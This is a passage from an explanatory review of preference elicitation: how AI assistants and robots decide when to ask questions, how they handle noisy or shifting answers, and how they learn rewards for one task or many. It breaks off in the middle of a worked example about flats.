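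In one type of puzzle, a group is choosing an apartment and the model isn't told how one member ranks two of the options. The model should ask about the ranking only if it could change which apartment is best for the group, and otherwise choose the best apartment. In other puzzles, the model isn't told how to combine everyone's preferences, such as whether to maximise the group's total satisfaction or help its least satisfied member. In a third type, there may be no apartment that meets the group's budget and commuting limits. If none does, asking about preferences can't help, so the model should suggest the smallest permitted change to the limits.

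The researchers built 4,320 puzzles of these kinds about apartments, meetings, allocating objects, and pairing people. The puzzles came in pairs that had the same type of gap, but acting was right in one puzzle and wrong in the other. A model that always asked or always acted would therefore get at most half of the decisions right. An exact solver determined the correct decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet were both good at detecting missing information but worse at recognizing when it didn't matter. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of the puzzles, but 303 of its 321 errors came in puzzles where it should have acted without asking. Its error rate was 14% in those puzzles and less than 1% in the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet's rates were 22% and 4%.

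Changing the instructions helped a good deal. The table shows how often each model got both puzzles in a pair right, using half of the original puzzles:

| Instructions | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-5-Sonnet | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 74% | 84% |
| Exact format for the response | 89% | 82% | 92% |
| Exact format and supporting evidence | 95% | 89% | 94% |

The evidence could be, for example, the best action under each possible ranking. Writing these actions down amounts to doing the shared-action test, so the models could often do this reasoning but didn't do it unprompted. A general reminder that they could ask or suggest a change made little difference once the format was clear.

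These models asked too readily, whereas the reasoning agents in the REVOIR experiments asked too rarely. This may be because Li and colleagues' puzzles make the missing information obvious and include asking as a possible response, while an ambiguous factual question looks like something to answer. Both mistakes would make sense if a model decides whether to ask based on how incomplete a request looks, without checking whether more information would change what it does.

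The rule itself can also require too many questions. When a puzzle accepts only the best option, the model has to ask even if the difference between options is trivial, as it might be between flats A and E.

### Asking in order to predict someone's answers

Other assistants ask questions to learn what a person is like rather than to decide on a particular action. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) uses a few survey answers to predict how someone would answer other questions. It represents the person's values as 32 numbers, each with some uncertainty, and uses them to adjust a language model to choose the answers that person would.

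VISTA picks the question expected to reveal the most about the user's answers to a target set of questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

Xu and colleagues tested this by replaying the recorded answers of 848 British and American people from the World Values Survey. VISTA could ask up to 10 of 131 questions before predicting eight answers it hadn't seen. It stopped after about eight questions on average and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy it would have gained from all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive test with its own stopping rule achieved at most 42%. On a second survey, of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA asked a quarter of the available questions and achieved 62% of the improvement.

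The 94% is a share of a small total improvement. VISTA beat the best version of the adaptive test by 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that even the complete questionnaire improves accuracy by only about three points.

VISTA falls between full-model and decision-targeted elicitation. It asks only about things that would help it predict the target answers, but it treats all of those answers as equally important. If it were predicting a tenant's answers to a housing survey, it might ask about size, since people who want a lot of space probably have similar views about gardens and storage, but the tenant's reply wouldn't help in choosing between A and B. Xu and colleagues caution that people's stated values are only modestly related to what they do.

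When there is no decision to aim at, as when a journalist interviews a source, an assistant has to rely on a language model's judgement of what is worth knowing. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) compared 11 models' judgements of which pieces of information were worth pursuing for various purposes. Most of the correlations between these judgements were between 0.2 and 0.6, so the choice of model could greatly affect what an interview covers.

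### How people react to being asked

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests its method in simulation and with people. A robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations and identifies which aspects the person taught poorly, such as how far to keep a cup of coffee from someone nearby. It then shows the teacher two movements that differ in that aspect, explains what to look at, and asks which one the teacher prefers. In the user study, asking about poorly taught aspects helped the robot learn what people wanted, as did explaining the questions, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. The robot still chose its questions by information gain, so this isn't a test of EVOI.

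A larger experiment suggests that asking questions can have an unwanted side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions before making its recommendations. In two of the three tasks, the recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it herself and respect her answer, but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

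| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they didn't report trusting the assistant more. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations took their answers into account, while the other group's were based on randomly chosen preferences.

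But people were also more likely to overlook mistakes in the parts they had been asked about. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted the response when the mistake was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the mistake in 23% and 37% of cases respectively. A better fit with their preferences doesn't easily explain why they were less likely to mention a missed deadline.

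The questions in this study were scripted, and an assistant that used EVOI might have asked different ones or none. The results still matter for such assistants, because EVOI normally counts only the effort of answering as a drawback and leaves out any mistakes people miss because they check less carefully. The results also weaken the case for acting first and relying on corrections. Even the people who were asked nothing accepted 39% of the faulty responses, so an assistant that shows the tenant a draft application shouldn't assume she will notice that it is for the wrong flat.

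## Wrong answers and preferences that form during questioning

People can make mistakes when they answer questions, just as they can overlook mistakes in a recommendation. Most of the methods described so far treat every answer as certain, so one wrong answer can lead to the wrong choice without anyone noticing.

Suppose the tenant's weights are 0.55 on cheapness, 0.2 on closeness and 0.25 on size. Flat A is worth 0.685 to her and B only 0.475. The adviser asks "A or B?", but she mixes up the addresses and says B. The adviser concludes that closeness matters more to her than cheapness and discards the half of the triangle that contains her true weights. B is the best flat for all the weights that remain, so its maximum regret over them is zero. The adviser ends the interview and recommends B as provably optimal, although it is worth 0.21 less to her than A.

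Nothing she says later can bring A back, because each answer only shrinks the set of possible weights. At best, a later answer will reveal the mistake by contradicting an earlier one. If the next question were whether the weight on cheapness is above 0.5, she would say yes. No weights fit both answers, because closeness would also have to be above 0.5, so the adviser would know that something had gone wrong. An analyst who wanted the full model might well ask this question, but a decision-targeted adviser has no reason to, because the choice already looks settled. Decision-targeted elicitation can therefore skip questions that would have exposed a mistake.

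The current-solution strategy is even more vulnerable to wrong answers here. It starts with "C or A?", and if the tenant wrongly says C, the adviser recommends B and stops. The adviser also recommends B if she correctly says A but then answers "A or B?" wrongly. With a 10% chance of error on each answer, the adviser recommends the wrong flat 19% of the time.

### Allowing for mistakes

An adviser who uses probabilities can treat an answer as evidence instead of proof. In the *constant-error model*, the person picks the worse option with a fixed probability, however much better the other option is. With a 10% error rate and the uniform prior, the answer "B" means there is a 90% chance that closeness outweighs cheapness. The adviser still recommends B, but with an expected loss of 0.02. The possibility of error lowers the question's EVOI from 0.1 to 0.08.

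Asking the same question again has an EVOI of zero. If the tenant repeats her answer, the recommendation stays the same, and if she changes it, the two answers cancel out and the flats are tied. But asking again, and a third time if the first two answers disagree, would cut the chance of choosing the wrong flat from 10% to 2.8%. This is worth 0.014 and takes about 1.2 extra questions on average. Questioning based on one-step EVOI can therefore stop too soon when answers are unreliable, as it did with the garden and the workshop.

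This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A tenant who hears the same question three times in a row will probably repeat her answer, so the adviser would need to test the same trade-off in a different way.

The *logistic model* makes mistakes more likely when two options are close. The probability that someone chooses x over y is

1/(1 + e^(−γ(u(x) − u(y))))

where a higher γ means more reliable answers. If the difference in utility is 1/γ, the person picks the worse option 27% of the time. If it is 5/γ, she does so less than 1% of the time.

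### What remains of the link between questions and recommendations

When answers are error-free, the best set to recommend is also the best choice query. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that this remains true under the constant-error model if we look for the best set of *at most* k options. We have to allow fewer than k because the person might pick an extra option by mistake. In one of their simulations with student rentals and logistic errors, the value of the recommended set peaked at eight options and then slowly declined.

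Under the logistic model, the link between the best recommendation set and the best question is only approximate. For pairs, the expected utility of the best recommendation set is at most 0.279/γ below what the best question would achieve, or 0.028 when γ = 10.

In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five options and two attributes, the best pair to recommend can differ from the best pair to ask about. With γ = 10, the same pair is best for both. With γ = 1, answers are close to random, and the best question compares an option that scores 0 and 0.75 on the two attributes with one that scores 1 and 0. People are more likely to choose correctly between these options because they are so different, but the first has the lowest expected utility of the five, so the pair makes a poor recommendation. Even this question has an EVOI of only 0.02, compared with 0.124 for the best question when answers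 are accurate.

A program may not need to consider mistakes when it chooses a question, as long as it allows for them when it interprets the answer. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with sets of three rentals, such a program found the best rental after about five questions when errors were rare and about 12 when they were more common. They saw no advantage in choosing the sets with errors in mind. But with the Boston housing data and the higher error rate, the program got stuck on an inferior house in a few runs.

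### Counting contradictions

Updating probabilities takes time and requires a prior. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, propose a method that needs neither a prior over preferences nor an estimate of the error rate:

1. The program draws several thousand sets of weights at random.
2. After each answer, it counts how many of the person's answers so far would be mistakes if a given set of weights were hers.
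3. It treats a set of weights as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest count.
4. If the same option is best for all the plausible weights, the program recommends it. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare two options that are each best for some of them.

The stopping rule is a tolerant version of minimax regret, because the recommended option has a maximum regret of zero over the plausible weights. A wrong answer adds one to the count for the person's true weights but doesn't eliminate them.

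With the four flats, the program would keep asking "A or B?" until one flat had been chosen three more times than the other. At a 10% error rate, again assuming independent mistakes, this would take 3.7 questions on average and choose the wrong flat about once in 730 interviews.

Escamocher and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated users who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. There were 1,000 options, each of them best for some set of weights. The table shows how often three methods found the user's best option:

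| Attributes | Minimax regret | Counting mistakes | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% after 4.6 questions | 100% after 10.7 | 97% after 12.1 |
| 4 | 34% after 7.8 | 100% after 22.2 | 99% after 17.9 |
| 5 | 34% after 11.9 | 97% after 30.4 | 97% after 26.5 |
| 6 | 28% after 16.7 | 100% after 35.9 | 100% after 35.9 |

The minimax-regret program, which used the current-solution strategy, had roughly the results we would expect if a single mistake usually ruined the interview. At this error rate, the chance of answering every question without a mistake is 59% for five questions and 28% for 12.

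The mistake-counting and Bayesian programs were more reliable than minimax regret, but they asked two to three times as many questions. The mistake-counting program took about 0.04 seconds per question, while the Bayesian one took 2.6 to 5.5. A variant that chose questions to split the plausible weights evenly needed only 28 questions with six attributes, but took almost five seconds to choose each one.

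The comparison probably understates how well minimax regret performs. It counts a recommendation as a failure even if it is almost as good as the best option, and with 1,000 contenders such near misses must be common. The simulated users were also as likely to make a mistake on an easy comparison as on a hard one. Still, a guarantee isn't justified when the program finds the best option in only a third of cases.

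Higher error rates make the new method less accurate too. With four attributes, it found the best option every time at error rates of up to 15%, but only 94% of the time at 20% and 88% at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as the program tolerates more mistakes. The proof requires that mistakes are independent, that each has a probability below one half, and that one of the sampled sets of weights would give the same answers as the person's own weights.

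### Close comparisons

Decision-targeted elicitation tends to ask about close contenders, which are the hardest options to compare. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who picks the wrong one of two nearly equal flats loses very little. Under the logistic model with γ = 10, the chance of a mistake and the average loss from it are:

| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the worse option | Expected loss |
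|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.019 |
| 0.13 | 21% | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The expected loss is highest for a moderate difference, where mistakes are still fairly common and already cost something.

But the table covers only someone who keeps the option she picks. An adviser also uses her answer to draw conclusions about other options, so choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options can lead to a large loss. Suppose the adviser describes two imaginary flats of the same size. One scores 0.55 on cheapness and 0.5 on closeness, and the other has the scores reversed. For the tenant with weights of 0.55, 0.2 and 0.25, the flats' values differ by less than 0.02, so she would choose the wrong one 46% of the time. If the adviser then concludes that closeness matters more to her and recommends B over A, she loses 0.21.

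"A or B?" tests the same trade-off, but the flats differ more, so her chance of a mistake is only 11%. Comparing a flat that is best on price and worst on everything else with one that is best on distance and worst on everything else would reduce it to 3%. Imaginary options can therefore improve on real ones under the logistic model, though not when answers are error-free, because they can make the contrast starker. The model may overstate this advantage, since it assumes that people judge a strange imaginary flat as easily as a real one.

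Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied this problem in robots that learn how a person wants them to move. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell those two speeds apart. Many robots at the time chose questions by *volume removal*, which favours questions that should rule out the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this method gives its highest score to a choice between two identical movements.

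Information gain avoids the problem if the program models mistakes realistically. It equals the uncertainty about the person's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if her preferences were known. For identical movements, the two uncertainties are equal, so the gain is zero. EVOI also avoids the problem under this condition, because an answer that is close to random can't justify changing the recommendation.

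Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who watched simulated movements and 12 who watched a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions. Both methods are designed to learn the full model, so the study supports asking questions people can answer but doesn't test decision-targeted elicitation.

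*DAPPER* (2025) later tested how similarity affects real answers by giving people a target and asking which of two robot movements was closer to it. People could also say that they couldn't tell. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even for the most similar movements, and always right when the movements were clearly different. This suggests that an adviser should let people say "about the same", an option that led to fewer wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. However, DAPPER's participants only had to judge a distance, while the tenant has to weigh rent against commuting.

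*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that difficult decisions reveal more about preferences. In its example, a doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor thinks missing a heart attack is compared with treating a healthy patient. If test results always made the diagnosis certain, every doctor would make the same decisions and an observer could learn nothing about the threshold. The number of decisions needed to estimate the threshold is inversely proportional to the frequency of cases near it.

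The two findings are compatible. In Laidlaw and Russell's work, "uncertain" means that the doctor is unsure of the facts, but the doctor still applies a fixed rule consistently. Decisions near a threshold are very informative if people make them consistently. If people waver, a program learns more from somewhat easier questions. For a decision-targeted program, the most important threshold is the one where its recommendation would change. That threshold may be far from the person's own point of indifference, as it was for most questions in the prenatal-testing study.

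Real people do change their answers when asked the same question again. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared in all ten daily sessions. On some of these, participants departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and they were less consistent on the comparisons they found difficult. The lower consistency on difficult comparisons fits the logistic model better than the constant-error one, and the rates suggest that a simulated error rate of 10% is not excessive.

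The source of the inconsistency also matters. A tenant may have stable weights but misjudge which flat is better overall, or her weights may vary, so that she thinks mostly about rent one moment and about her commute the next. A starker comparison reduces the first kind of error but does little about the second, because whichever attribute is on her mind will decide her answer however far apart the flats are. When people misjudged overall value in Keswani and colleagues' simulations, a Bayesian program that chose questions by information gain still learned faster than one that chose them at random. When people's weights varied from question to question, the two programs did about equally well at almost every level of variation.

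### Preferences that form during the interview

So far, we have assumed that the tenant already has preferences but sometimes misreports them. Behavioural research suggests that people often work out what they want while they are choosing, especially in unfamiliar situations. When they do, the questions can influence the preferences they are supposed to measure.

Suppose the list also includes flat H, which scores 0.4 on cheapness, 0.4 on closeness and 1 on size. At the start, the tenant would weight these attributes 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45, making H worth 0.67 and A 0.625. The adviser first asks "A or B?", and the tenant spends ten minutes thinking about rent and train times. By the time the adviser asks "A or H?", her weights have shifted to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3. A is now worth 0.635 and H 0.58, so she picks A. If the conversation had started with size, she might have chosen H.

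A narrow set of questions could plausibly do more of this than a broad one, since it draws attention to a few attributes and leaves the others out. Full-model elicitation largely has the same problem, since its results also depend on the order of the questions and the method the analyst uses. Leaving out an attribute is harmless if the remaining options are equal on it, as A and B are on size.

Decision-targeted elicitation has two extra weaknesses. First, it uses early answers to eliminate options, and the proof that an option can't be the best holds only if the person's weights stay the same. Second, it stops early. Keswani and colleagues cite research showing that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar situation are the least stable, and an interview of two or three questions may collect only those choices.

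Keswani and colleagues' simulations test part of this argument. Their simulated people changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some began to care about only one attribute, some went from caring about one attribute to caring about all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. The researchers measured how well each program predicted 1,000 other comparisons. Before the change, programs that adapted their questions to earlier answers always did better than random questions. After the change, the Bayesian program often regained its lead within 10 to 20 questions if there were five attributes. If there were ten attributes and the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, the adaptive programs often did no better than random questions for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse.

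So the reply is only partly right. Outdated answers mislead every method, but an adaptive program also uses them to decide what to ask next. All the programs in this test were learning the full model, so the test doesn't show whether decision-targeted questions would do better or worse. I expect them to do worse after a large change in preferences, because an adviser who has already eliminated an option won't ask about it again.

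Some evidence suggests that real preferences change over longer periods. In the kidney study, the weights that best explained many participants' answers varied considerably from one day to the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. It repeated six comparisons within each session and across sessions, which helps separate momentary wavering from a change of mind. These were moral judgements about strangers, though, and people may be steadier about where they want to live.

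It is still unclear whether narrow questions distort choices more than broad ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a short targeted interview or a full one and checking later whether they still agreed with their choice. In the study of AI assistants by Zheng and colleagues, people were more likely to overlook mistakes in the parts of a task they had been asked about, which gives some cause for concern.

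Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people construct some of their preferences and think that recommender systems should help them do so. They argue that a system still has to elicit those preferences, wherever they came from. That is fair, but preferences that form during questioning are a reason to let people get used to the task first. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rank the features before the interview to make their answers more consistent. An adviser could also ask the deciding question again at the end.

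### When the utility function has the wrong form

Accurate, stable answers can also mislead the adviser if the person's preferences don't have the form the adviser assumes. Suppose the tenant has no car and couldn't get to work from any flat that scores below 0.3 on closeness, so such a flat is worth nothing to her. Her utility for the other flats is additive, with weights of 0.7 on cheapness, 0.1 on closeness and 0.2 on size. A is therefore worth 0, B 0.41, C 0.49 and D 0.27.

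C is her best flat, but the adviser has already ruled it out because no additive utility function would make it the best. When the adviser asks "A or B?", she truthfully says B. The adviser wrongly infers that closeness matters more to her than cheapness and recommends B. Under the current-solution strategy, the adviser asks "C or A?", she says C, and the adviser recommends B without asking her to compare B with C.

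Asking "B or C?" would reveal the problem, because a tenant with an additive utility function who prefers C to B must care more about cheapness, and would therefore have chosen A over B. A program that tolerates mistakes might treat this contradiction as one and ask "A or B?" again. She would say B every time, and the program would become increasingly confident in the wrong flat. Random mistakes tend to disappear when an adviser repeats a question, so if the same contradiction keeps coming back, the adviser should question the form of the utility function.

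Keswani and colleagues also simulated this kind of problem. Some simulated people used if-then rules, some had preferences in which attributes interacted, and others cared about attributes that the program didn't know about. The program always assumed an additive function. Adaptive questions still worked better than random ones when there were only a few interactions, but they lost this advantage as the mismatch grew. They were sometimes worse than random questions for people who used if-then rules on a small number of attributes. More questions can only lead such a program to the additive function that fits best, which may still predict badly.

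This concern is realistic, since the same paper cites research in which nonlinear models often fit people's moral judgements best. A more flexible utility function would help, but it has more coefficients to learn. An easier precaution is to show the person a few discarded options next to the recommendation. This tenant would choose C after seeing it next to B.

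## Learning preferences for one task or for many

A tenant may not need another flat for years, but a household robot makes decisions for the same person every day. It could ask her a few questions before each task, or learn her preferences thoroughly once and reuse them. The fuller model takes longer to learn, but the robot can also use it for tasks nobody anticipated.

### Rewards and policies

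Much of the research on this choice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* assigns a number to each *state*, or situation the program can be in. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and its *return* is the total reward the program can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. If the reward function describes what a person wants, the policy with the highest return is best for her.

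The return has the same form as an additive utility function. If f(s) is how often a policy π can be expected to visit state s, and r(s) is the reward there, then

G(π) = f(s₁)r(s₁) + f(s₂)r(s₂) + …

Policies correspond to flats, visit frequencies to scores, and rewards to weights. If two policies visit a state equally often, that state's reward can't affect which policy is better, just as the weight on size can't affect the choice between flats A and B.

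### Asking what separates the best policies

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but the robot can take only four steps. Two routes could be best. Both go past the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. To learn the whole reward function, the robot would have to ask the person to rate all four foods, but it can choose the route with ratings for just the apple and the corn.

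Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), finds such questions as follows:

1. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have.
2. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and finds the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
3. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.
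5. It updates the distribution and repeats. When the questions run out, it returns the best policy for the average of the remaining reward functions.

Suppose the robot is equally unsure about every food, with a variance of 1 for each rating. The difference in return between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2 if the ratings are independent. An accurate rating of the apple reduces this to 1, and an accurate rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. A rating of the cherry would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the return of each route, but the variance of the difference would stay at 2.

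IDRL is close to EVOI, but the two can favour different questions. In the example of the four flats, with the prior that favours cheapness, only A and B can be candidates, and their difference is 0.6(w₁ − w₂). The answer to "B or C?" reveals whether w₁ exceeds w₂ by more than 1/3. This answer is harder to predict than the one to "A or B?", so it yields about twice as much information about the difference between A and B. IDRL would therefore start with "B or C?", although that question has zero EVOI and 60% of tenants would then have to answer "A or B?" as well. This happens because IDRL's criterion includes information about the size of a difference, even when only its direction matters.

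### A better policy from a worse model

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots, a Swimmer and an Ant, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The reward function had 39 unknown weights, three for each of the corridor's 13 cells, so 20 ratings were too few to learn them all. The table shows the regret of the resulting policies after 20 ratings.

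| How the program chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, with candidates chosen only at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, with new candidates after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL began with clips near the robot's starting point and moved along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, and choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random.

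IDRL found better policies without learning a more accurate reward function. In the Swimmer task, its reward estimate was not necessarily more accurate overall than the other methods' estimates. In three smaller environments, its average error over all states was usually larger. The robot in the food example would have the same problem, since it would choose the right route without learning whether the person likes pears.

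In the corridor tasks, IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods, because it had to train new candidate policies after every question. Choosing the candidates only once reduced this to 20 hours for the Swimmer and 10 for the Ant, but lost much of the improvement in regret.

The results were also less impressive elsewhere. In a simple driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing questions for information gain about the reward. With neural networks and 1,400 comparisons of clips, it learned good policies faster on average over eight standard robot-control tasks, but results varied by task. It was clearly ahead in Hopper, about level in Walker2d, and worse than random questions in HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours instead of 20. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available to ask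 about. With only five runs per task, the average across tasks is more informative than the result for any one task.

### Preparing for other tasks

Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalises, since they designed it to find a good policy for a single environment. If the food-collecting robot were given more time, it could reach the pear but wouldn't have learned whether the pear was worth collecting. They suggest that a future version could look for rewards that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

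Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, learn the person's reward function only up to a *behavioural equivalence*. Their method doesn't distinguish between reward functions that lead to similar behaviour in a chosen respect, which the designer specifies according to what the reward function is for.

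An adviser who has to recommend one of the four flats can treat all tenants who put low rent ahead of closeness alike, because they should all get A. To rank the flats, the adviser has to distinguish among these tenants, because they can still disagree about B and C.

The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two sets of weights are alike in the chosen respect. The program then asks the question that maximises

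Σᵣ P(r) E[f(w, w′) | r]

where w and w′ are two sets of weights drawn independently from the distribution that would remain after answer r. Any of the remaining sets could be the person's own, so the program tries to make them agree with one another. Once they agree in the chosen respect, more questions are pointless, however much the weights still differ.

Ellis and colleagues show that one choice of f gives ordinary information gain. If f instead subtracts the utility lost by following one set's favourite option when the other set is correct, the method targets the decision. With the prior that favours cheapness, this version would ask "A or B?", which IDRL would not.

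Ellis and colleagues tested three broader kinds of agreement between two reward functions. The first requires both functions to predict the same answers to comparisons. The second uses EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions but ignores differences that can't change the best policy. The third requires both functions to rank a given set of behaviours similarly. For the first and third, the designer can take the comparisons or behaviours from the place where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about somewhere else.

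They used this to study *transfer*, which means learning preferences in one setting and applying them in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the program asked about the movements of one robot arm, a Sawyer, and used the answers to control another, a Jaco. It had to learn where the patient wanted the spoon.
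- In a writing task, it compared comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and then judged comments from one about philosophy.

In all three, the versions of the new method that the researchers could apply beat information gain about the weights, by as much as 85% on some measures. But the researchers simulated the person every time, even in the Reddit task, where they drew 50 random sets of weights to represent different views of good writing. The method also needs examples from the second setting, which an adviser won't have if she knows only that the tenant will move again some day.

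### When the task narrows the question

More recent work has tested when it helps to aim at the policy instead of the rewards. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study programs that learn by requesting demonstrations from an expert. One version chooses the demonstration expected to reveal most about the rewards. Another classifies the actions of its current policy as correct, nearly correct or wrong, and chooses the demonstration expected to reveal most about this classification. A refinement of the second version gives more weight to states that the policy visits often.

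In a 10-by-10 grid where the robot always started from one of two places, the refined version did much better than the one that targeted rewards. After 50 demonstrations of single actions, its policy had no regret, and the program calculated at least a 90% probability that the regret was no more than 0.1. Targeting the policy without the weighting did not give this advantage. In an 8-by-8 grid where the robot was equally likely to start anywhere, targeting the policy and targeting the rewards worked about equally well, both for learning the rewards and for finding a good policy.

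The difference makes sense because a robot that can start from only two places may never come near most of the grid, so it can leave many rewards unexplored. If it can start anywhere, nearly every reward matters to some decision, so it can leave few unexplored.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of a demonstration or comparison relative to what the reward function will be used for, so the same feedback can be valuable for one use and worthless for another.

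### Choosing situations that reveal more

A robot that will work in many places can also learn more by asking questions in different environments. If all the flats the adviser shows the tenant are the same size, her choices will never reveal how much she cares about space, however many flats she compares. Similarly, some differences between reward functions may not affect what an expert does in one environment, so more demonstrations there would not reveal them.

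In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program choose the environment for each demonstration. It first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. Then it picks the environment that should add most to what it has learned, giving priority to the parts of the reward function that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

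They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals whose rewards were the same in every maze. Without the initial round, their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the initial round, which the theoretical guarantee requires, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

Surprisingly, the program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that none of the reachable places was better than another. Since every policy was equally good in such a maze, the demonstration was useful only for other mazes. A program designed only to perform well in that maze would have had no reason to ask for it.

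Varying the environment doesn't always help. When all the environments revealed the same things about the rewards, every method Villin and colleagues tried performed similarly. The gains were largest when some environments differed greatly from the rest. In that case, after 100 demonstrations, the version without an initial round had a worst-case loss of 0.126 over 1,000 new environments, compared with 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for using only one. If a new environment depends on rewards that none of the training environments could reveal, more demonstrations in the training environments can't remove the resulting error.

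A more accurate reward function doesn't necessarily lead to much better decisions. CRED, the method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), designs environments to make its questions more informative. In tests with ten simulated users, it reduced the error in the learned rewards by 84% on a grid and 97% on street maps compared with the best competing method. But the accuracy of its policies in new environments rose by only 5 percentage points on the grid and 1 on the maps. The map policies were already about 90% accurate before any questions, because the reward function strongly favoured reaching the destination.

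### Good results from targeting the parameters

Programs that try to learn the reward function itself can still produce good policies from few questions. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose the comparisons they expect to be most informative about a neural network's parameters. Tracking uncertainty about every parameter would take too much computation, so their program tracks it for only 200 combinations of parameters.

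After 60 comparisons in each of 12 simulated tasks, including walking and twirling a pen with a robot hand, the learned rewards led to policies that were as good as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the true rewards. The neural-network test of IDRL used 1,400 comparisons, but the tasks and training methods differed. Zhou and Biyik also found that several ways of representing uncertainty led to similar policies in the end, though some predicted preferences better. They didn't compare any decision-targeted methods, so the study doesn't show whether IDRL or EVOI would have needed fewer questions.

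A program can also focus its questions on some of the parameters. Merker and colleagues, whose robot asks about the things a person taught poorly, start with a prior that is narrow for well-taught features and completely open for poorly taught ones. Features that a language model classifies as irrelevant get weights close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then concentrates them on the poorly taught features. In simulations with few questions, this prior improved results by up to 30.8% over the usual one. The method reduces the number of questions without tying the answers to one decision, but it still depends on correctly identifying the irrelevant features.

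### When a full model pays for itself

Suppose an adviser can learn a tenant's full preference model with 20 questions and then handle every decision without further questions. Asking only what each decision requires takes 4 questions per decision. Both approaches take 20 questions for five decisions, and learning the full model takes fewer questions in total from the sixth decision on.

This treats each decision as a fresh start, but earlier answers usually help with later ones. Suppose the tenant has said that cheapness matters more to her than closeness, and two more flats come up, the large flat H from the earlier example and a new one, J:

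| Flat | Cheapness | Closeness to work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| J | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

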